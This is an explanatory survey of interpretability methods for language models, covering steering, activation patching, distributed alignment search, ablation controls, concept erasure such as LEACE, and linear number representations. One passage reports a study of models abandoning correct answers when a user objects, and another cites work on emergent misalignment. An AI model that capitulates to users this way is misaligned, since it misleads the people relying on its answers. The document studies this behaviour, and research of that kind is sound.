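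A high score doesn't establish what the subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace that scored perfectly for the relation between the two words, but it actually held the identity of each word separately. It therefore helps to test rival variables. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for length comparisons by comparing two candidate sets of variables, the differences between the numbers and between the units, and the original numbers and units.

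A learned swap can also work through a part of the model that is normally inactive, according to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks a property but no later layer uses it, while the second affects the output but is always 0. The original input's activation is (0, 0) and the other input's is (2, 0). Replacing the original's component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with the other's gives (1, 1). The second coordinate is now 1 and changes the output, although it was 0 for both inputs.

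Learned swaps can have a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. For example, if the model's answer depends on a score of 3a − 2b, and a and b are both 1 higher in the second input, replacing both raises the score by 1, but replacing only a raises it by 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found this pattern in real models. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, swapping a single direction learned by DAS at the last step before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole activation there. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole swap rather than to make the new answer likely. So a bigger effect from a learned direction is weak evidence that the direction isolates the concept better.

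### Choices that change the result

The method used to find a direction matters even when different methods seem to give similar directions. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used five methods to find a sentiment direction from short artificial film reviews. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The researchers then patched directions found by such methods in Pythia 1.4B as it classified real film reviews. At each method's best layer, the DAS direction flipped 53.5% of the answers, the difference of means 17.4%, the first principal component 12.3% and a random direction 0.6%. DAS has an advantage here because it is trained to change the answer.

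Researchers also have to choose which layer to ablate, and a probe's fit may not help them choose. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) fitted a probe with 4,096 weights to 26 number sizes. The fit was perfect at every layer, as expected with so many weights, so it couldn't show which layer to choose. If a direction is ablated at only one layer, later layers can write the component along it back, so some researchers ablate the direction at every layer. This stops later layers from restoring the component, but a direction fitted at one layer may represent something else at another.

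Ablating a direction at only some token positions can show where a model stores information. Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction in Pythia 2.8B at every token and layer, using reviews that the model had classified correctly, and accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Ablating it only at commas still reduced accuracy to 82%. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model seems to store a summary of the preceding phrase there.

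The share of the effect that depends on the commas varies with the measure. The commas account for 18 of the 38 points of lost accuracy, so Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the effect depends on them. But the full ablation shrank the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative" by 71%, while the comma ablation shrank it by 18%, about a quarter as much.

A measure can also miss serious damage. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) pushed a model toward Chinese while it answered 200 science questions. With a strong push, the model wrote in Chinese every time, which would be a perfect score if only the language were checked, but it never gave a valid final answer.

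### Sufficiency and necessity

Steering and patching test whether a direction is sufficient for a behavior. If adding a direction makes a model reply in Chinese, the direction is enough to produce Chinese in that setting. Ablation is meant to show that the direction is necessary, by showing that Chinese replies stop when it is removed. Both kinds of evidence are limited to the conditions tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as evidence of necessity for a particular distribution of inputs, and steering as evidence of sufficiency in a particular context.

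A direction can be sufficient to produce a behavior without being necessary for it. Suppose a model has two copies of a "reply in Chinese" signal and replies in Chinese whenever either is on. Switching on one copy during an English conversation makes the model reply in Chinese, but deleting one copy during a Chinese conversation changes nothing, because the other is still on. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified model, in which how well patching works and how much damage ablation does depend on different quantities.

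*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends patching in both directions. Patching an activation from a working run into a broken one tests whether it restores the behaviour, and patching from the broken run into the working one tests whether the behaviour then fails. An ablation that changes nothing may have failed to remove the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that new probes could still recover it after ablation.

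The opposite mistake is to treat any drop in performance as evidence that the task under study depends specifically on the deleted direction. Deleting a direction required for fluent text would hurt almost every task, including the one under study. The control experiments are meant to detect this general damage.

### What counts as a fair control

The usual control is to repeat the intervention on a random direction. In a residual stream with d dimensions, a random direction holds on average only 1/d of an activation's squared length, or about 0.02% when d is 4,096. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) deleted concept directions in 472 concept-model pairs, which removed an average of 66.3% of the separation between classes. Deleting random directions removed about 1/d, as geometry alone would predict, so this comparison rules out very little.

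A direction found by fitting usually accounts for far more variance than a random one. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned directions accounted for between 1.6% and 4.8% of the variance, while random directions averaged at most 0.26%. None of the 500 random directions matched the learned one. A random direction with matched variance is a fairer control. One can be found by drawing random mixtures of the leading principal components and keeping those with about the right variance. Another control is a direction fitted to shuffled labels using the same procedure as for the real one.

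The basic control for ablating a subspace is to ablate a random subspace of equal dimension. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) used this control when ablating a subspace that holds the number of characters in a line of text. Ablating the character-count subspace did a lot of damage only where the next token was a line break, which is where the count should matter. However, two subspaces of equal dimension can still differ in how much variance they capture. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its control can't show whether an effect is specific to the ablated direction or would result from ablating any direction the model measurably uses.

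A control can also be a realistic edit with the wrong content. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) studied models writing a number digit by digit, and changed the part of the activation that affects only the later digits. For the control, it took this part from an unrelated number, which preserves the size and statistics of a natural edit. This control tests whether the specific value matters, so it was expected to affect the output. The model often followed the value it received, writing the unrelated number's last digit in 49.1% of cases.

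Comparing a direction with a single random one is rarely enough. Steele, Wen and Han (2026, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*) gave Qwen2.5 3B texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and tried to control which colour it named. Steering with a difference of means succeeded 48% of the time, while three random directions tested the same way succeeded between 2% and 57% of the time. Steering would look like a clear success against the weakest of those three, but it was no better than chance, since random directions ranged from 16% to 58% over 20 draws.

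Researchers can also ablate a direction that failed their validation test, as a negative control. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for a direction behind a model's switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when a user objects. In Qwen2.5 7B they found one that passed their test, and ablating it cut the switches by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 8.3. Their control was a direction in Qwen2.5 1.5B that failed the test. Ablating it cut the switches by 2.1 points, which could easily be chance.

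The rejected direction is a weaker control than it seems, because the interval for its effect runs from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1 and so doesn't exclude an effect as large as the one in the bigger model. A rejected direction in the bigger model would also have been a closer match. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is more informative. Ablating a direction that only just passed the test had no clear effect there, and the interval excludes a fall of 4.8 points.

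### The language a model replies in

Srivastav's study of language combines steering, ablation and a random control. Its most detailed results come from Qwen 3.5 2B, which has 24 layers. At each layer, Srivastav took activations for matching English and Chinese sentences and chose the principal component that best separated the two languages.

Steering toward Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters in the replies Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a push of the same length in a random direction. Steering toward English left 0.1% Chinese characters, compared with 86.6% for the random push. Because the lengths match, this is a fair test of whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. But the push toward Chinese was five times the average distance between the two languages, so it moved activations well past their normal range for Chinese sentences.

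The ablation set the coordinate along the axis to its mean, one layer at a time. Without ablation, 89.0% of the characters were Chinese. Ablating the axis in the early and middle layers barely changed that share, while ablating it at layer 24, the last layer, reduced it to 17.6%. The difference may be because no later layer can restore what is removed at layer 24, or because the model makes little use of the axes in earlier layers.

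Srivastav doesn't conclude that the axis is strictly necessary for the model to represent language. With the coordinate in a neutral position, the model seems to default to English, and other parts of the activation may still encode that the conversation is in Chinese.

### Answering or asking back

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied requests that mildly conflict with common values, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama 3.3 70B answered many of them but responded to 42 out of 100 with a clarifying question. The direction was the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 40 of 80. In a test on 50 prompts, steering along this direction either lowered the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 0% or raised it to 86%. The largest vectors added were about as long as a typical activation at that layer.

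For the ablation, Jalal-Kamali projected the direction to zero at all 80 layers, so that later layers couldn't write it back. Each half of the prompts served as the test set for a direction fitted on the other half. The number of clarifying questions changed as follows:

| Condition | First test half | Second test half |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
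| Random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The two fitted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of prompts. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most replies but hardly changed how many were clarifying questions. Some clarifying questions remained after the fitted direction was removed, which suggests that it accounts for most but not all of the behaviour.

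This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice between answering and asking, but it's less clear that the drop comes from missing information. If both groups of prompts sit well to one side of zero, like the film reviews at 8 and 10, projecting to zero could push the model strongly toward answering. Repeating the experiment with projection to the mean would show whether it did. The control was also a single random direction in each half, and its variance wasn't matched to the fitted direction's.

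### How many dimensions carry an effect

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used steering, erasure and learned swaps to study how models represent whether an answer is correct. In *The Confidence Manifold*, they argue that the three methods test different things, although researchers often present them together as evidence that a concept occupies a small subspace.

Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. In Qwen2 7B, steering one way along the direction raised the error rate from 56% to 61%, and steering the other way lowered it to 52%. Random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than one percentage point. This shows that the direction has an effect, but the output could also depend on many other directions.

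Cho and colleagues erased the direction that linear probes use to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and detection fell to chance in all five models tested. They take this as evidence that the direction is necessary, but it shows only that detection depends on the direction, which is a weaker claim than that the model depends on it to answer well. The result also doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses to represent correctness. For a property with two values, deleting one well-chosen direction can make every linear probe fail, even if the model's own mechanism uses eight dimensions.

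DAS can set an upper limit on how many dimensions carry an effect, because researchers choose how many to swap. Cho and colleagues tried values from 1 to 32. The swaps worked best with one to five dimensions, and in four of the five models they worked less well with 32. The researchers conclude that at most five dimensions carry the effect in these models, at the layers they tested.

That is a limit on how many dimensions are enough to change the prediction, but the model may use more. Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that a single trained direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation, so a swap in a few dimensions might succeed even if the information is spread more widely. Replacing the whole activation at the same layer and token would show how much of the effect comes from the model and how much from the search.

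## Why a removed direction can leave the information in place

Suppose an activation stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads y from the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe now gets 0 for every input, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. The model fails if its later layers use the first copy, and behaves as before if they use the second. The information is still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

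Jiang, who gives this example, recommends a refit check, which involves training a new probe on the ablated activations to see whether it can still predict the property. An ablation passes only if the new probe does no better than guessing.

### Old probes and new ones

Jiang ran the check on small four-layer networks trained from scratch on one of three tasks. In the first, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the second, it tracks the order of three objects as each token shuffles them. In the third, it outputs the nesting depth of a string of brackets. Jiang used five architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention, and two older recurrent designs. Each architecture was trained four times on each task, giving 60 networks.

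Deleting the probe's direction almost never removed the information. For bracket depth in the transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. For parity in Mamba, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. The same deletion reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third on brackets, but by at most 4.9% on the other two tasks. Without refitting the probe, one might conclude that the networks need bracket depth but not parity.

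A probe can also stop working even when no direction has been removed. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that judged whether one statement follows from another. When they fitted a probe under the ordinary question and tested it under the negated question, its AUROC (the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.504, no better than guessing. A probe fitted under the negated question reached 0.827, so the model's judgment was still readable, but along a different direction.

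### Deleting until no linear probe works

If one deletion isn't enough, the obvious remedy is to repeat it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which works as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Delete the direction it reads from every activation.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when no new probe beats always guessing the most common class.

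Each round trains a new linear probe and moves the activations into its nullspace, the set of vectors for which the probe's weighted sum is zero. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to word vectors to remove the difference between words with male and female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

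This method reversed Jiang's conclusion about parity. Single deletions had caused only small drops in accuracy because they removed too little. On the parity and shuffling tasks, Jiang deleted all the directions that the successive probes had found and measured the loss as a share of the network's accuracy above chance. The loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 0.039 for random subspaces of equal dimension. Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M, two pretrained models fine-tuned on parity, lost 0.71 and 0.89 respectively, compared with under 0.03 for random subspaces.

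The evidence is limited because both pretrained models are tiny by current standards and the erasure in them was mostly incomplete. Jiang stopped at 256 of their 768 dimensions, where the probe had fallen to chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs across parity and brackets. The losses also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. The random subspaces matched the erased ones in dimension but not in variance, so they may understate how much damage a deletion of that size does. Even so, Pythia already lost 0.42 on the bracket task when 256 random dimensions were deleted.

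In one run, by contrast, Jiang deleted 23 directions from a four-layer Mamba trained on parity, and a new probe then reached only 51.4% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The network still performed as well as before. The deletion came after the last layer, so almost no computation remained that could have rebuilt the parity. The network may have kept a nonlinear trace of the parity that the probe couldn't detect.

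### The smallest edit that works

Iterative nullspace projection can delete far more than the concept. The earlier example, with a concept plus noise in the first coordinate and the same noise alone in the second, shows why. There the best probe has weights (1, −1), while the class means differ along (1, 0). Take two inputs that have the same noise, 0.4, but opposite values of the concept:

| Edit | Concept is +1 | Concept is −1 |
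|---|---|---|
| None | (1.4, 0.4) | (−0.6, 0.4) |
| Delete the probe's direction | (0.9, 0.9) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Delete the next probe's direction too | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Delete only the difference of means | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) |
| LEACE | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) |

Deleting the probe's direction leaves the two inputs separated, so a new probe can still read the concept, though with more noise. Deleting the new probe's direction as well erases the concept, but also everything else in the plane. Deleting the difference-of-means direction instead erases the concept in one step. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one such deletion removed gender information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, while disturbing the rest of the space less.

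LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes only the concept and keeps the noise in both coordinates. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, define the edit as

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

Here m is the mean activation. The matrix W whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from h removes the concept. In the example, this means reading the concept with the best probe, (1, −1), and subtracting it along the difference of means, (1, 0). Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit with the same guarantee changes the activations less in average squared distance.

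Linear probes are guaranteed to do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. Probes are normally trained with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, for which the average loss over a set of outputs is at least the loss at their average. A probe therefore does no better than it would if every activation were replaced by its class mean. If the class means are all equal, the probe would then give the same output for every class, which is a constant guess.

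### Testing behaviour after erasure

Amnesic probing erases a property from a model's representations and tests how the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to erase a grammatical property from BERT, then measured how well the model still predicted words. As one control, they deleted the same number of random directions. As another, they gave the erased property back as an explicit label and retrained the output layer, to check whether losing that property could account for the damage to the predictions.

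The results were clear for coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Deleting the directions for them lowered accuracy on visible words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Giving the labels back raised accuracy to 97.3%, above the original because the retraining also helps. For grammatical relations between words, the method deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the damage could have come from the number of dimensions deleted.

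The choice of erasure method can change at which layer a property seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, yet a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is easier to attribute to part of speech because much less other information was removed.

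LEACE also changes activations little enough to be used at every layer of a model. Belrose and colleagues fit it to the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second, fit it again there, and continue to the last layer. Refitting matters because each edit changes the activations that the next layer produces. In LLaMA 7B, removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces left the error at 0.69, while an older eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. The older method alone would have exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

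### What survives linear erasure

A nonlinear model can sometimes fully recover a concept after linear erasure. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every member of one class, and is −1 for half of the other class and +1 for the rest. LEACE erases a concept by making the class means equal, but here both means are already 0, so it changes nothing. An MLP can still separate the classes perfectly by squaring the coordinate, which gives 0 for the first class and 1 for the second.

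Even a linear threshold on this coordinate can classify inputs better than chance. If the classes are equally large, a cut at 0.5 classifies 75% of the inputs correctly: all of the first class and half of the second. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. If two thirds of the second class were at −1 and one third at +2, the class means would still be equal, but ranking the inputs by this coordinate would give an AUROC of 0.67 in one of the two orders. A refit check should therefore report the new probe's loss as well as its accuracy.

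Nonlinear erasure would close this gap, but nobody has a reliable method for it. Belrose and colleagues note that an eraser designed to block one family of nonlinear probes tends to fail against another. They conjecture that blocking all of them without badly damaging the activation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Jiang tried nonlinear probes, which improved on the linear ones by at most 0.75 percentage points at the main layers. However, those probes were applied to the original activations, where the linear probes were already above 99%, so they can't show whether any nonlinear information remained after the erasure.

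### When the model makes up for the loss

An ablation can remove the information completely at one place without affecting behaviour, because the model gets it from somewhere else. Attention can bring it back from another token, or a later component can take over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found components in language models that are normally inactive but start working when researchers ablate another one. They named this the hydra effect. The effect makes a useful component look unimportant, and a refit check at the ablated layer won't reveal it.

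Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied a related problem in models that reason without writing out their steps. These models produce a few vectors, called latent thoughts, and feed them back in as input before answering. In a version of GPT-2 trained with a method called Coconut, removing all the latent thoughts lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.7% to 7.7%, but accuracy on problems about finding a path through a graph only fell from 98.0% to 97.8%. We can't tell from this small drop alone whether the model ignored the thoughts on the graph problems or switched to another way of solving them once the thoughts were gone.

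To test whether the model used its thoughts, Aswal and colleagues ran it on a different problem and patched in activations from the original one. On the graph problems, patching the thoughts did nothing to restore the original answer, so the model probably wasn't using them. In a variant with a less orderly training schedule, patching the thoughts strongly influenced the answers, so that model did use them, even though removing them raised its accuracy on arithmetic from 30.8% to 39.1%.

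### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Patching can mislead too, because a swap along one direction may work through a normally inactive part of the model, as in the previous section's example. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how such a direction arises:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Activations along the first part of the direction differ between the two inputs but don't affect the output, while activations along the second part can affect the output but are the same for both inputs. Patching either part alone therefore does nothing. Patching the combined direction changes the output because the difference along the first part also shifts the activation along the second.

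This can happen in MLPs because their hidden layer has more coordinates than their output, so many hidden directions don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues found an apparent case in GPT-2, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". A learned direction inside an MLP layer seemed to hold the order of the two names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. To test a patch, they remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output. If the patch then stops working, it depended on that part. They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to this problem.

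Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that a good direction can contain a part that the output ignores, and argue with a toy network that the test would reject such a direction. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The second value is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third, and (0, 0, 1) is the right direction to patch. Removing the part of this direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

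However, patching requires a unit vector, and the vector used in this calculation, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of only 0.45. Scaled to length 1, it gives the hidden values (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the direction does pass the test. But the patch gets the right output by switching on the second hidden value, which is 0 for every real input, so the network never produces its own outputs this way.

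Wu and colleagues' other objection, that the patches rarely change the model's answer, is stronger. Patching along the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP layers switched the answer to the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves 91.6% of these problems. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the scores of the two names moved. If a patch shifts the scores but rarely changes the answer, it is weak evidence that researchers would mistake such patches for a real mechanism. The algebra still shows that a successful patch may not follow the model's normal route, but it is less certain how often this misleads researchers in practice.

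### Activations the model never produces

Makelov and colleagues show that a patched activation can be perpendicular to both of the activations it came from, and later layers' responses to such an input may reveal little about how the model normally works. Deletion carries the same risk. After Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of Pythia 12B, the model's error was 3.20 bits per byte, compared with 2.66 for a predictor that ignores context and uses only how common each token is. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than that predictor, so some of the damage probably came from activations that the later layers had never had to handle.

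### A better score in the wrong language

An ablation that improves performance raises the same doubts as one that harms it. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues weakened a "language subspace" in a model's middle layers and strengthened it near the output. They reported better answers to maths problems in several languages, and the proposed explanation was that language-specific information interferes with reasoning.

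Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this idea with 250 problems in eleven languages and four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They first deleted ten-dimensional language subspaces and ran the refit check. Deleting a subspace built from each language's average activation lowered the old probe's accuracy from 100% to between 24% and 36% in three of the models. New probes stayed above 99.7% in all four. Deleting the ten directions with the most variation, found without language labels, lowered the old probe's accuracy about as much. The drop therefore didn't even show that the deleted directions were specific to language.

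They then tried 37 versions of the intervention on Qwen2.5 7B while it answered. The results for the two most successful were as follows:

| Version | Correct answer | Reply in the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Largest gain in correct answers | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Largest gain in both | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The version that gave the most correct answers often replied in another language. Punglia and colleagues got a similar gain without changing the activations, by leaving each problem in its original language but replacing the worked examples and answer cue with Chinese ones. Accuracy rose by 3.42 percentage points, and the share of replies in the right language fell by 95 points. The simplest explanation is that the model does maths better in some languages than in others. A milder version raised the share of replies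 that were both correct and in the right language by 1.60 points, but Punglia and colleagues chose it on the same problems they used to measure its effect, so the gain needs testing on new ones.

### Readable quantities on an unused route

Arithmetic allows a sharper test, because researchers can write down in advance what a model might compute. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit at position D, counting from 0 on the right, is

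⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

In base 8, the digit of 255 at position 2 is 3. Dividing 255 by 8² = 64 gives about 3.98, which rounds down to 3, and the remainder when 3 is divided by 8 is 3. The models answered 99.83% of new problems correctly.

Linear probes recovered the value at every step of this calculation. At the token for D, they predicted B^D with an R² of 1.00 and N / B^D with 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. At the output position, they predicted the final digit with 0.94. A linear fit to the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 to 0.50, so the activations contained more than the inputs in their original form. But probes predicted some of the intermediate values nearly as well in untrained networks with random weights, a first hint that they weren't detecting a learned procedure.

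Darade and Thorat next blocked the output positions from attending to the token for D, and accuracy fell to 32%. To test what this route carries, they replaced the information that the output receives from this token with the information from another problem. Changing N alone never changed the answer, though it should have if the route carried N / B^D. Changing B alone never changed it either. When only D differed, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The output therefore used only the digit position from that token, although the activation there also held the quotient. Without this test, the probes and the drop in accuracy would have looked like strong evidence that the model passes on N / B^D.

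The conclusion applies only to this route. N and B reach the output by separate paths, and the model may still compute something like the formula once all three have reached the output.

### If any map is allowed

Researchers use distributed alignment search to look for a rotation that lines up directions in a model with the variables of an algorithm. Allowing any invertible function in place of the rotation would remove the restriction to linear maps, but it would make the search too permissive. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any neural network to any algorithm.

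The map alone can make a false theory pass a swap test. Suppose a model determines whether n is even from its last digit. Under a rival theory, it divides n by 7, giving a quotient a and a remainder b, and checks whether a + b is even. Both methods always agree, since n = 7a + b. Let the map recover n from the activation and convert it to (a, b), so that 37 becomes (5, 2) and 24 becomes (3, 3). Replacing the remainder for 37 with the one for 24 gives (5, 3), which the map converts back into the model's ordinary activation for 38. The model then uses the last digit, 8, and answers "even", as the rival theory predicts. Every swap of this kind will succeed, although the model never divides by 7.

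Restricting the map to rotations prevents this trick, but it also assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, which may itself be in question. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma. For maps between these two extremes, they find no principled way to weigh added complexity against a better match.

### What a drop in performance permits

For an ablation with a fair random control, the possible conclusions are these:

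| Result | A new probe still reads the property | No new linear probe beats guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop | The model depends on something in the deleted directions. Whether it needs the property is open. | The model probably needs the property here, or something deleted along with it. Abnormal activations could also explain the drop. |
| Small drop | The model may be using what remains, or may not use the property at all. | The model can do without the linearly readable form here. It may use a nonlinear form, another token or a backup. |

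None of these results shows whether the code is linear or nonlinear. A large drop shows that something in the deleted subspace mattered, but not how it was arranged there. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, deleting the plane would equally harm a model that moves around the circle and a model that treats the seven points as separate items, picking out each one with its own linear weights.

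A small drop in accuracy is also inconclusive. In the parity-of-a-sum example, suppose the two numbers' parities are stored as p and q. Even sums lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and odd sums at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If all four points are equally common, both classes have a mean of (0, 0). LEACE therefore leaves every activation unchanged, so the refit check passes and the model's answers can't change. The model might be multiplying p by q to get the answer, or it might not be using them at all. Flipping the sign of p alone would distinguish these cases, because a model that uses the product should then switch between "even" and "odd".

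## The size of a number as a line

A number's size seems easy to store along a straight direction because numbers are ordered. To look for such a direction, researchers fit a linear probe that predicts the number, or often its logarithm when the numbers span a wide range. The probe's weight vector, rescaled to length 1, is the magnitude direction. Many studies fit the probe with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Others use partial least squares (PLS), which computes a few directions along which the activations vary most closely with the value.

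### What the spacing predicts

Numbers can lie on a straight line without being evenly spaced. The spacing is even if the coordinate of n is proportional to n, but if the coordinate is proportional to log n, pairs of numbers with the same ratio are the same distance apart. A representation is monotonic if larger numbers lie further along the line, whatever the spacing.

| Spacing | From 1 to 2 | From 10 to 20 | From 10 to 11 |
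|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Logarithmic (base 10) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Monotonic | Anything above 0 | More than from 10 to 11 | Anything above 0 |

A good linear fit doesn't show that a model spaces numbers evenly along a line. If a model stored a number n only as log n, a linear probe predicting n from that one coordinate would reach an R² of 0.99 on the whole numbers from 500 to 1,000, and 0.76 on those from 1 to 1,000. In a real model, the probe can also use thousands of other coordinates to correct for uneven spacing.

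### Years, places and sums

Some of the best-known lines of this kind represent dates and places. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through the Llama 2 models and fitted ridge probes to the activation at the last token of each name. In the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, the probes' predictions had an R² of 0.91 for the coordinates of places around the world, 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, and only 0.36 for the coordinates of places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did little or no better.

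Gurnee and Tegmark note that a model might store only which country a place is in. A probe could then predict latitude by adding up the country directions, each weighted by that country's latitude. To test this, they fitted probes with whole countries left out. The error on places in those countries rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where guessing gives 0.5. The probes put these countries roughly in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position, so the probes had learned part of the map from the labels.

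To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point along them. The activity of one neuron in Llama 2 7B correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Holding it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a work. But when they set the neuron to zero on Wikipedia text, eight of the ten tokens whose predictions worsened most were parts of titles or names, and two were digits of a year. The neuron influences the model's predictions of dates, among other things, but neither test removes the date direction itself.

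The release dates may lie on a curve rather than a straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data, fitted flexible functions of the date to the activations at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, and found a curve through several dimensions. A linear probe can still read the year from such a curve, as it can from the parabola described earlier.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found that seven PLS directions were enough to predict Llama 2 13B's answers about birth years with an R² of 0.91. They then intervened by adding different amounts of a single direction. The model normally gives 1902 for the philosopher Karl Popper. Pushing one way along the first direction produced 1929, 1932 and 1941, while pushing the other way produced 1882, then 1619, then 1815. The model's answer for the population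 of Zittau, a German town, rose from 40,000 to 10 million, 1.3 billion and finally 7.5 billion. The last two are familiar figures for China and the Earth, so the model may have been moving between numbers common in its training data.

The edits also affected properties they weren't meant to change. Heinzerling and Inui measured the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the model's answer. In Llama 2 7B, it averaged 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. The gap was wider in the 13B model, at 0.85 and 0.58. Some of this effect is expected, since people born later usually die later. But the smaller model may also have a general small-to-large direction that it converts into years, metres or people depending on the question.

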